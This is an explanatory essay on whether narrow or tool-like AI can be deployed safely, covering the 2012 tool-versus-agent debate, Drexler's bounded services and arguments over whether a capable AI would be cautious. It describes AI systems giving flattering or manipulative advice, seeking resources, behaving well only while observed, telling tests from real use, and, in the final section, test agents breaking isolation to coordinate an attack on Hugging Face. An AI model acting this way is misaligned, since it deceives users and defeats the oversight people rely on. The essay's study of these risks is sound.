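# Whether narrow, tool-like AI can be deployed safely when it far exceeds humans in its domain

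## What makes an AI system a narrow tool

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform every human at some well-defined tasks. Chess and Go programs beat the best human players, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than any biologist could by inspection. Such systems are *superhuman in a domain*, meaning that they do better than a field's best specialists on the usual tests of that field.

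Many people hold that a narrow AI system is safe to deploy, however capable it becomes, as long as it remains a tool, meaning that it answers a person's questions and the person decides what to do. Others reply that calling a system a tool makes it sound safer than it is. The two sides had a well-known exchange in 2012 over whether advanced AI should work like a route planner. They still disagree, partly because they often use the same words to mean different things.

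### Who acts, and over what range

Here, a *tool* is an AI system that computes an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. A satellite navigation app, for example, draws a route that the driver is free to ignore. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. A driverless taxi is an agent, and so is a program that compares flights and pays for them when someone tells it to book a holiday. An *oracle* is the most restricted kind of tool, one that only answers questions. A chatbot with no access to the web or to anyone's files is an oracle when someone asks it how long cooked rice keeps.

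These terms describe who acts, which is separate from how many kinds of task a system can do. A *narrow system* is one that its developers built and trained for one kind of task, like the spam filter in an email account. A *general-purpose model*, usually trained on text, can do many unrelated tasks. ChatGPT, for example, can translate a menu and find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula. Each of the earlier terms can apply to either kind of system. The driverless taxi is a narrow agent, and the chatbot answering the question about rice is a general-purpose model working as an oracle.

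Not everyone draws the lines in these places. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, even among the companies that sell them. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf. Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and keeps control over how it does the task. The confusion reaches users too. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some participants hesitated to type a request at all, because they could not tell how much the agent would go and do in response. (Engineers also use "tool" for any function that an agent can call, such as a web search, so that a model "with tools" is usually less of a tool in the sense used here.)

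A small piece of engineering often separates a tool from an agent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them. They also compare a medical system that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor with one that administers the treatment through a connected device. Both versions of each system could use the same model. They conclude that a model needs a fresh assessment whenever someone gives it new connections or deploys it in a new setting.

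### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes sorting AI systems by risk according to how strong they are in autonomy, generality and intelligence. His essay *Keep the Future Human*, which calls for a halt to the development of superhuman general AI, gives a rough test for each property, with examples. These include GPT-4 and o3, two OpenAI models of which o3 is much better at reasoning, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several board games and video games.

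| Property | A system is strong in it if it... | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | can do many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or could easily be made to | driverless cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | has a wide scope, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, driverless cars |
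| Intelligence | matches human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general model, across a broad range) | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

The chapter *Engineering the future* in *Keep the Future Human* describes three systems that Aguirre counts among the least problematic, each strong in at most one of autonomy, generality and capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general, because it will try to answer almost anything, but it is weak and takes no action by itself. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading Go players, is highly capable, but it is narrow and easy to control. Systems that combine two of these properties are more useful and more dangerous, and Aguirre expects that managing them will take major efforts. He thinks only the combination of all three, which he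 says is so far unique to humans, should stay off limits.

Aguirre turns this into a proposal for regulation. A system strong in one property would need no permission for training, but might need an approved safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) before release. A system strong in two would require registration with a national authority, a safety case and independent audits. A developer would need the authority's approval before training a system strong in all three. He would prohibit training or using systems above a fixed limit on computing power until an international agreement lifted the limit.

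The reason for treating narrow systems more leniently is that their failures are limited in scope. No human can predict the moves of a top chess program (anyone who could would play as well as it does), but it will only play chess. In Aguirre's terms, its results are unpredictable, but its scope and behavior are predictable. All three are unpredictable in a general-purpose model, because training on text from every walk of life produces abilities that nobody planned. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made much the same argument at a forum in Seoul in September 2026, saying that a narrow system usually fails within its limited task, whereas a general agent can fail in many more ways. He gave protein folding as an example of the narrow systems he would like to see more of (Viet Nam News, 2026).

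Aguirre writes that a system that is more of a tool "isn't inherently unsafe", which is a weaker claim than saying it is safe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw has no plans and does nothing until somebody picks it up, but it can still cause serious injury.

The scheme has some weak points, two of which Aguirre acknowledges. One is that it counts properties but ignores subject matter. An expert system for virology could be narrow and entirely passive, which would put it in a lenient tier beside AlphaGo, though Aguirre says in a footnote that it probably belongs in a higher one. This concession matters because subject matter also limits the case Yampolskiy made in Seoul for regulating narrow tools as little as possible. He argued that a narrow tool someone chooses to use does not harm other people, which is true of a chess program but not of a program that helps its user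 make a virus more contagious.

The other is that pushing hard on any one of the properties tends to raise the rest. Aguirre doubts that anyone can easily build a system that is extremely general and capable but hard to turn into an agent. His test for autonomy therefore covers systems that someone could easily make autonomous, as well as those that already are. In an interview for a technology podcast, TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he described current systems as mostly tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something". But a capable general model sits idle largely because of how people have set it up, and they can change the setup in an afternoon.

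A third difficulty is that Aguirre uses the single word "autonomy" for both a system's freedom to act and the reach of its actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who have a similar scheme, score autonomy separately from *efficacy*, which is how much a system can affect the world. On their scale of 0 to 5, AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, when it can operate a computer. AlphaGo picks its moves without help, but they affect only a Go board, so it scores 1 for efficacy, while Claude scores 3.

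Knowing that a system only gives advice is limited reassurance, because advice can have effects through the people who follow it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count these effects when they rate efficacy. On their scale, a system that can only talk, but whose talk thoroughly reshapes what people do, scores 4, the same score they give a Waymo driverless taxi.

### Narrow systems and general models that excel in one field

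"Superhuman at mathematics" and "superhuman at protein folding" usually describe different kinds of AI system. AlphaFold is a narrow system that is superhuman at protein folding. A language model that outdoes mathematicians is a general-purpose model that has become superhuman in one of its many domains, and it keeps its other abilities while it works on a proof.

An influential grid by Morris and colleagues, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, sorts systems by performance and breadth. The cell for narrow systems that outperform all humans contains AlphaFold, the game-playing program AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish. The cell for general systems at that level was empty. The 2024 paper adds a column between narrow and general for systems that reach expert level in several skills while staying competent at the rest.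 Aguirre foresaw a similar system, in which a developer might spend half its computing budget on general training and half on a few specialties, and achieve superhuman skill in those specialties and near-human general ability.

The strongest systems of late 2026 are general-purpose models, and people widely use them as agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level general intelligence, which it defines as roughly matching a median human on most cognitive tasks. The year's achievements it lists include a computer-checkable proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and nobody built a separate narrow system for either task.

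Evidence about narrow systems does not carry over neatly to general ones. A decade of harmless Go programs is little evidence that a general model that plays superb Go would be safe. A company can restrict a general model to a single job, for example by instructing it to discuss only tax law, but the model itself remains as broad as before. AlphaFold has no abilities outside its domain to restrict. It learned about proteins, and by Aguirre's figures it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

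The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is still blurry in places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, defines narrow AI as AI for one specific task or a few very similar ones. It classes AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related jobs, such as predicting where a small molecule will bind. Aguirre, however, lists AlphaFold as a standard example of narrow AI. Both classifications are defensible, but a regulator who wrote "narrow" into a law would have to choose one.

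### Four questions about deployment

Whether a system is safe to deploy depends on four questions more specific than whether it is "narrow" or a "tool." A system can do well on three of them and fail badly on the fourth.

A system can score above humans on a set of test cases and still give wrong answers on the different inputs it meets in use. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term *out-of-distribution failure* for a system that breaks down on inputs unlike those in its training. Narrowness can make this worse, since a narrow system has no wider knowledge to fall back on. Aguirre gives the example of driving, where a car needs a good deal of general knowledge about the world to be reliable enough, even though the task looks narrow. People have also learned to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, by steering it into positions that it misjudges.

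*Can a person tell when the answers are wrong?* The case for tools is that a person decides whether to act on their output, but this offers some protection only if that person can spot a bad answer. That is difficult when the system is superhuman, because its users know less than it does in its domain. A surprising move from a Go program might be brilliant or a blunder, and a human expert may not be able to tell which. Sometimes people can check an answer independently, for example with a laboratory experiment. When they can't, they tend to rely on the system's output without enough scrutiny, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls *automation bias*. If an investor approves every trade that an advisory program suggests, the program is in effect an agent whose actions are slightly delayed.

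*Can someone use the answers to do serious harm?* A system that does only what it is asked may still be dangerous if its user is malicious. Such a user could do the most harm with a virology tool that was perfectly accurate and obedient. The risk depends mostly on the subject matter and who has access. A Go program is of almost no use to a malicious user, while a program that designs new proteins could help make a medicine or a toxin. Aguirre adds that once a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to download and modify, users can probably remove its safeguards.

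*Could the system come to pursue ends of its own?* This is the worry behind the pet tiger. AlphaGo has a goal in some sense, but its makers trained it to have that goal, which is to win at Go and concerns nothing beyond the board. A chatbot mostly takes its goal from its user. Aguirre insists that AI systems can also form goals that nobody gave them and that relate only loosely to their training. This is hard to imagine in a program that maps protein sequences to shapes, but much easier in a general-purpose model that makes plans and knows a great deal about people. Testing may not settle whether a model has formed such goals, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

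## The 2012 argument that advanced AI should work like a route planner

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group that studied how to keep a future superhuman AI from harming people. His second objection, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. Karnofsky thought that it could be a tool instead, that a tool would be far safer, and that software was already going in that direction.

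### Google Maps as the model for advanced AI

Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes. It compares routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program doesn't benefit when a driver follows its route, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. He thought programmers could build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, along the same lines.

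He described tools and agents as two-step programs that share their first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed data set D. A tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions score well. An agent carries out A. In an earlier exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky had written the tool out as a short program. Simplified, it looks like this:

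```
goal = work_out_what_the_user_wants(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    remember the action with the highest score so far
report(best_action)
```

Adding one more line, `execute(best_action)`, makes the program an agent. Suppose a shopkeeper asks the version without that line how many umbrellas to order for next month. Each costs $4 and sells for $10, and unsold ones are worth nothing. From past sales, the program estimates even odds of a dry month, in which customers buy 100, and a wet one, in which they buy 300. An order of 100 earns $600 either way. An order of 300 earns $1,800 in a wet month and loses $200 in a dry one, for an average of $800. The program reports 300 as the best order, followed by 200 (an average of $700) and 100.

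The shopkeeper knows that the city will dig up the street next month, which isn't in the data, and orders 50. With the extra line, the program would have ordered 300 before the shopkeeper read anything. Both versions do the same calculation, but the tool is safer because a person with information missing from the data can check the result before the order is placed.

Karnofsky expected AGI to work like this by default. He argued that practically all software, including the most intelligent programs of the time, could already run as a tool. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily list its top candidates with a score for each. He also suspected, with less confidence, that any intelligent system has to consider and score actions before it takes one, in which case programmers can always make it stop after the scoring. By "tool" he meant a program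 with no goals of its own, unlike the "oracle" in the institute's writings, which was a confined AI with goals. He added that people could even use a powerful tool to help work out how to build a safe agent.

Some people told Karnofsky that a tool would have to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more, and that people could gradually stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience showed that this was safe. Others expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code. He saw no reason why a tool couldn't go through a set number of rounds of improvement and still be a tool when it stopped.

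The objection that has held up best is that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky did not rule this out, but he thought anyone reckless enough to do it would also ignore the institute's safety theories. He therefore saw the remedy as security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

### Whether people could judge the plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the short program leaves everything difficult to functions it names but doesn't define. Nobody knew how to write a function that works out what a user wants, or one that predicts the consequences of any action in the world. Nobody could check all possible actions either. Even a real route planner doesn't check every route, and some faster methods only guarantee a route within a known margin of the best.

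The Rubik's Cube shows how quickly finding the best solution gets hard. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Even that program doesn't always find the shortest solution. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine that plans across every field would return whichever good answer its search happened to reach, so its answers would depend on the details of the search as well as on the goal. He also concluded that, unlike Google Maps, such a machine would have to do original research and write its own programs to outdo humanity.

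He expected the last line, which only reports the result, to cause just as much trouble. A chess computer might report that you must move a pawn or lose the game, but the true reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, but no human could confirm from the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

After a dozen such answers, people might add to the program's goal that plans must be understandable, but then they have to define what counts as a good explanation. If the program scores explanations by how accurate the user's beliefs end up, it may favor a self-fulfilling prediction. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. If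 the program instead scores only the final outcome, it may tell people falsehoods that lead them to that outcome.

The worry about understanding what users want looks weaker now than in 2012. Language models learned what people usually mean by a request from enormous amounts of human text, without anyone having to write that function by hand. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Ben West (2023) invited forum readers to look back on the debate. One reply discussed an old example from the institute's circle, a machine that keeps filling a cauldron until it floods the room. The commenter said that ChatGPT already interpreted most requests with common sense and that a robot running a similar model probably would too.

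The claim that plans are hard to check has held up better, though some are easier to check than others. Biologists can make a protein that an AI proposes and see whether it works, even if they don't understand the computation behind it. But a government that asks for a plan to reform its banks can't test it on a whole country before adopting it.

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong focused on the summary that the user sees. He imagined someone asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. In Karnofsky's picture, the tool might list "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases", and people would pick the second. Armstrong thought each entry on a real list would instead be a long sequence of small steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and people would depend on the tool's description of where the steps lead.

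Someone therefore has to tell the tool what makes a description good. If the rule is that people should later agree the description was good, a plan that ends by altering their minds will satisfy that rule. People can't solve this by choosing the best of several descriptions, because they don't know what each one describes. They could spot-check a few, which Armstrong considered better than nothing.

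Armstrong also thought that a tool would favor seductive plans. A plan that starts by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude would fail because people would become suspicious and stop following it. A tool that searches for plans that will succeed would reject it and propose plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He concluded that a tool was slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

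A commenter on his essay objected that a tool isn't trying to bring about P at all and only reports which plans would produce the most of it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the point more precise. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, separates advice chosen for the results it will produce from advice chosen for the results it would produce *if the client followed it*. In the first case, the program scores a piece of advice as

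probability that the client follows it × value if followed.

Suppose the best plan for the shop is worth $800, and the shopkeeper will follow an honest description of it half the time. A worse plan is worth $600, but the shopkeeper will follow a flattering description of it nine times in ten. Ignored advice is worth nothing. If the program multiplies each plan's value by the probability that the shopkeeper follows it, the honest advice scores $400 and the flattering advice $540, so the program gives the flattering advice. If it scores only the value of the plan when followed, the honest advice scores $800 and the flattering advice $600, and extra persuasion adds nothing to the score.

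This removes the incentive that Armstrong described, at least when developers can make sure that the program really scores advice this way. But a horrifying plan that would achieve the stated goal can now rank first, and people have to recognize it. Drexler accepts that safety then depends on how good the options are and how well the system assesses them. He also warns that companies competing for customers may prefer the flattering version, since advice that people like sells better than advice that helps them.

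### Dangerous plans from a search with no goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a tool could become dangerous without anyone giving it a goal in the world. A programmer gives the software a formal test of success and has it search for a solution. This is ordinary engineering when the search is weak, but a very strong search may also require the software to plan how to search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes the main passages in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

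Bostrom imagines such software finding a plan that begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt the work. The software would arrive at this plan because it was the most likely way to complete the search, even if the software had no desire for power. He suggests that programmers would do better to build an agent from the start, since they could then see more easily which criteria will determine what it does.

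Such a plan can do harm only if the search can find it and something carries it out. A chess engine examines millions of positions a second, but it considers only chess moves, so it can't produce a plan to buy a server. The umbrella program can only pick a number. Making these searches stronger improves the chess and the stock control. A planner for any problem has no such limit, because its candidates can include anything a person could describe, even changes to its own hardware. Bostrom's software also acts on its plan for the search without showing it to anyone, which requires access to networks or accounts that developers can withhold. His argument gives good reason to distrust the kind of general tool Karnofsky wanted, but much less reason to distrust a narrow one.

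### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern argues that even if tools were safe, people would abandon them. People would rather be taken to their destination than get good directions from Google Maps and have to drive. A tool that only advises leaves some of the work to its user, and as the tool improves, the user becomes the slowest part of the process.

Gwern quantifies this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a decision takes, improving the machine can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/*h*. When a human check takes up half the time in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program only doubles the speed, a limit that doesn't apply to a competitor who removes the check.

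People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", humans and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and the humans helped by picking among its suggestions. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

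Drexler replies that this pressure is strong only where speed matters. He expects people to hand over tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares within fractions of a second. Strategic decisions leave time to think, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, from which a leader in a hurry can choose in seconds. This argument is persuasive for a cabinet or a board of directors, but most work consists of small decisions that few people want to review one by one, so much of it could pass to agents while the people at the top kept their authority.

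Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be smarter, because a program learns faster when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If it tests random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it can choose each temperature, it needs only ten, because it can test 500 first, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. For simple problems like this, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε with random examples and as log(1/ε) with chosen ones.

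Programs also do better when they can decide which parts of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard question, or how to set up their own training. Some skills are nearly impossible to learn unless the program can choose its own actions. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that only studied the record would never learn what a good grip looks like. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough training it should perform at least as well as any tool.

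These are good arguments about how to *train* a system, but they have less bearing on how people must use it afterwards. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Its moves during this training affected only simulated boards. Anyone could then use the finished program as a tool that shows a human player its preferred move.

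Where no good simulation exists, the system has to learn from real people. Gwern's example is YouTube, whose old program predicted the next video a user would watch. The program that replaced it took account of where its recommendations would lead. In a talk Gwern quotes, the project's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

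Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a tool. So many drivers follow its directions that the directions change the traffic, and if each driver gets the route that is quickest for one car, all of them may end up slower. Google presumably also tests variations on its users and keeps those that increase usage. Gwern calls the result a "secret agent", a system that adjusts its behavior to maximize something its users never see. The label overstates Google Maps' autonomy, since Google's staff choose what to test and keep. But the example shows that Karnofsky was considering a single driver, and that the same program can have very different effects across a whole city.

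### Drexler's many bounded services

Drexler doubted that anyone needed a general-purpose agent. In his account, *comprehensive AI services*, superhuman AI consists of many systems that each do a bounded job. Together they are general because one of the jobs is to develop new services. This also answers another of Bostrom's points, that the tasks in a modern economy are too many and too changeable for anyone to write special software for each. Drexler's AI systems would write most of that software as it was needed.

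Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job is to turn one text into another, and it ends when the text is finished. Developers who train it for quality and efficiency will tend to remove any computation that doesn't help with translating. Drexler writes that the AI systems that would help develop others "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

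He combines such parts into larger abilities. For example, someone who wants a new aircraft describes it to a conversational system. A second system turns the description into a technical specification, and a third generates designs, simulates them and scores them. Other, separately trained systems look for flaws, and people choose among the designs that survive. None of these systems has the task of changing the world at large or improving itself. Some systems can also speed up AI research by producing better methods and components for building others, while each finished product stays fixed until its developers upgrade it.

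Drexler's arrangement includes agents such as driverless cars, but a driverless car performs a bounded service, and its makers improve it centrally with data from the whole fleet. He wants to avoid a single system that has all the abilities, pursues long-term goals and rewrites itself. Splitting up the work lets people test each part separately and use one system to check another, which is hard to do with the steps inside a single system.

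Drexler acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services that can build any software can also build a dangerous general agent. He thinks someone probably will build one unless others actively prevent it, though by then people would have superhuman services to help them contain it. Malicious people could also use the services. Many connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, which he leaves for further study.

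### How the predictions turned out

For the first couple of years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people used general-purpose models much as Karnofsky had imagined, asking questions, reading the answers and deciding what to do. When West asked in April 2023 who had been right, one commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing this kind of AI so early but thought Gwern's prediction was "winning out in the end", because companies were trying to turn the models into agents as fast as they could.

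Another commenter thought both camps had been fairly wrong. Single systems had become useful for far more things than supporters of tool AI expected, yet they showed hardly any agency. This surprised the commenter, who would have expected such general ability to require agency. A third was already sure that AI was heading for general agents unless people coordinated to prevent it, and promised to admit a serious error if the best systems of 2028 were still basically autocomplete.

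The change came before 2028. From 2025 people increasingly used the models as agents, especially for programming, and what developers changed was close to the one extra line in Karnofsky's scheme. They put the model inside a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that decides when to call the model and what to do with its output. The scaffold runs the command the model suggests, instead of just displaying it, and feeds the result back to the model. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had expected something similar. In the Asterisk interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he equates the "bureaucracies" in his earlier forecast with agent scaffolding.

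The programmer Simon Willison describes how several coding agents create a plan file and update it as they work through larger problems. Karnofsky's tool would have written that file for a person to approve, whereas the agents use it mainly to keep track of their own work. Many agents ask before they run a command, but users who get tired of being asked can turn this off. Karnofsky proposed a similar but more gradual relaxation for data collection.

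Other kinds of work changed more slowly, as the title of Newport's essay *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* suggests. One reader of the essay proposed that this was because programming has much more structure than buying plane tickets or negotiating the price of a house.

Karnofsky was right that a very capable general system could run as a tool and that programmers could separate the plan from its execution. He didn't foresee how little protection this would give. Programmers can also easily connect the two steps, and customers wanted them connected once the models were good enough. The security measures he recommended against people who launch unsafe agents make little sense when agents are a standard product.

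Gwern's economic argument has held up best. The argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Models became remarkably capable by predicting text, before anyone let them do much, but later models owe much of their skill at reasoning to reinforcement learning, the kind of learning Gwern recommended. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different approaches and the training strengthens those that succeed.

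Drexler judged in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023) that his earlier report's abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". Companies do sell AI as services, and most sessions with a language model have a limited task and an end. But his judgment seems generous, because he expected separate systems with separate skills, and in practice the same model often does the translating, the design work and the checking. A fault in that model can affect every service at once, including the one meant to catch it.

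In 2012, Karnofsky guessed that experts had good reasons not to worry about advanced AI, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reports that he stopped believing this after getting to know the field, because no established field had the relevant expertise. He later joined Anthropic, which sells both chatbots and agents. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that if humanity stays as reckless as it is, the odds of things going well are roughly even.

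## Whether a capable machine would be cautious and sensible

Karnofsky counted on a person to read a plan and reject it if it was bad. A more optimistic view is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would reject a bad plan first, since any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that its makers didn't want such a plan. If that is right, even a powerful agent would be fairly safe. For years people argued about this with thought experiments, and in 2026 they also got detailed records of real agents doing things their makers did not want.

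### The dopamine drip

In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The machine would have followed its programming, but hardly anyone would want the result. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told similar stories. In one, a machine rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. In another, a machine that learned to recognize smiles fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

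The AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that these stories contradict themselves. In numbered steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that could put all of humanity on a drip by force would have to be extremely intelligent.
2. It would therefore know that its makers did not mean this by "pleasure", especially as they would be telling it so.
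3. It would also know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts have fuzzy edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
4. An intelligent system that knows this will suspect a mistake when its conclusion clashes with strong evidence.
5. So the machine would stop and check before it went ahead.

A machine that carried on regardless would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks no coherent intelligence could do this while knowing how often it errs. He expects a machine with this flaw to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

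Loosemore blames the stories on a picture of AI as a logic engine with one explicit goal at the top. He prefers a design in which many weak constraints influence each decision and the system chooses whatever satisfies most of them. Suppose someone asks such a system to make their grandmother happy on her birthday. Drugging her might score well on happiness alone, but she would refuse, her doctor would object, and birthdays usually involve cake and company. Together, these considerations would lead the system to drop the idea, even if none were decisive alone. Loosemore points out that nobody had ever built a logic engine with human-level general intelligence, while about seven billion systems of the other kind already existed in the form of humans.

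Programmers could also add code that makes the machine consult them. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might get more of it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. He has a point if the program can't act without approval, but if approval only adds to a score, the machine has a reason to obtain it in whatever way is easiest.

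### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, replying to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument, agreed that a superintelligent machine would understand its makers, probably better than they understand themselves. But understanding what people want doesn't make a system act on it.

Loosemore's argument is weakest at its fourth step. Evidence can correct the machine if it is wrong about what dopamine does to the brain, but if its goal is a certain level of dopamine, its makers' protests give it no new information about dopamine. It can agree that they chose the wrong goal and carry on, just as an accountant can use a loophole while knowing exactly what legislators intended.

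Bensinger argued that if programmers tried to solve this by telling the machine to do what people mean, they would have to build the instruction into an early version that was not yet clever enough to understand it. They couldn't ask the finished superintelligence for help, and if they got the instruction slightly wrong, the machine might later recognize the error but have no reason to fix it.

Ordinary optimization software has produced a harmless version of this problem. The mathematician George Dantzig once used a computer to plan a weight-loss diet for himself, and it prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. The answer was correct for the problem as he had written it. Loosemore could fairly say that this program understood nothing about food or people, and that a program with so little understanding would never take over the world. The program was also a tool, so Dantzig could read the diet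 and reject it.

Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, came to think that Loosemore had found a real flaw in the standard stories, including some that Sotala had helped to spread. People would have tried a machine on smaller jobs, such as stacking blocks, turning off the lights or discussing a line in a sonnet, before putting it in charge of human happiness. Each of these jobs requires knowing a good deal about what the speaker has in mind. A machine that could misread "make people happy" as badly as the one in Marcus's example would already have failed at them, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

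Sotala separated two claims. The first, which he thought most people would accept, was that an AI can do harm merely by being indifferent to something people value. The second was that getting an AI to care about human values is extremely difficult. He now defended only a weaker version of the second, that human values are harder to learn and *internalize* than most other concepts.

His example was an acquaintance who described having no emotional empathy. Until fairly late in life, this person believed that people who were hurt cried on purpose to win sympathy. This was completely wrong, but the person was popular and even charming. A machine could likewise behave well in every test while having quite different values. It might also behave well only while people could hold it to account, as some humans do until they gain power.

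A later objection was that Bensinger's reply assumes a goal that someone wrote by hand, whereas a language model learns what people mean from human text, and its makers then train it to act on that knowledge. This is a fair objection, because the genie argument shows only that a machine *could* know what people want and ignore it, and gives little evidence of how likely this is for a system built in another way. But the objection doesn't prove Loosemore right, since training might also reward a model for something other than what its makers want. People have to observe how models behave to find out how often a model knows what people want and does something else.

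### The case for calm in 2026

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, is a prominent defender of the view that AI is still a tool. In a September 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, he called current systems "very general tools". He accepts that they can do a lot of damage, but compares them to a toy that a child might choke on, which nobody thinks intends harm. He objects whenever people describe AI as having intentions or goals of its own.

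Kaplan wrote in the magazine Persuasion in July that fears of a machine takeover rest on three mistaken beliefs: that intelligence is a single quantity on which machines can overtake people, that programs can improve themselves without limit, and that they will develop their own goals. He thinks models have become easier to direct and understand, because people can now give a computer instructions in ordinary language and read its reasoning. When he tells his Tesla to take him to the grocery store, it drives to his usual Safeway.

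Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* (2026), written by a physicist by training who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey, makes the closest argument to Loosemore's in recent commentary. It suggests that a true intelligence might realize that it knows the physical world only secondhand, and therefore "tread with caution". It also suggests that such an intelligence might see that it depends on people to run its power stations and data centers.

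The essay presents this as speculation, and its main concern is incomplete intelligences with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure. Distinguishing these from truly intelligent systems is sensible, but it limits how reassuring the caution argument can be. If a reckless system doesn't count as truly intelligent, no reckless system can refute the claim that truly intelligent systems would be cautious, and the claim can't be used to predict whether a system that a company is about to deploy will be careful.

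### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave each agent a task from ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which the agent must use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

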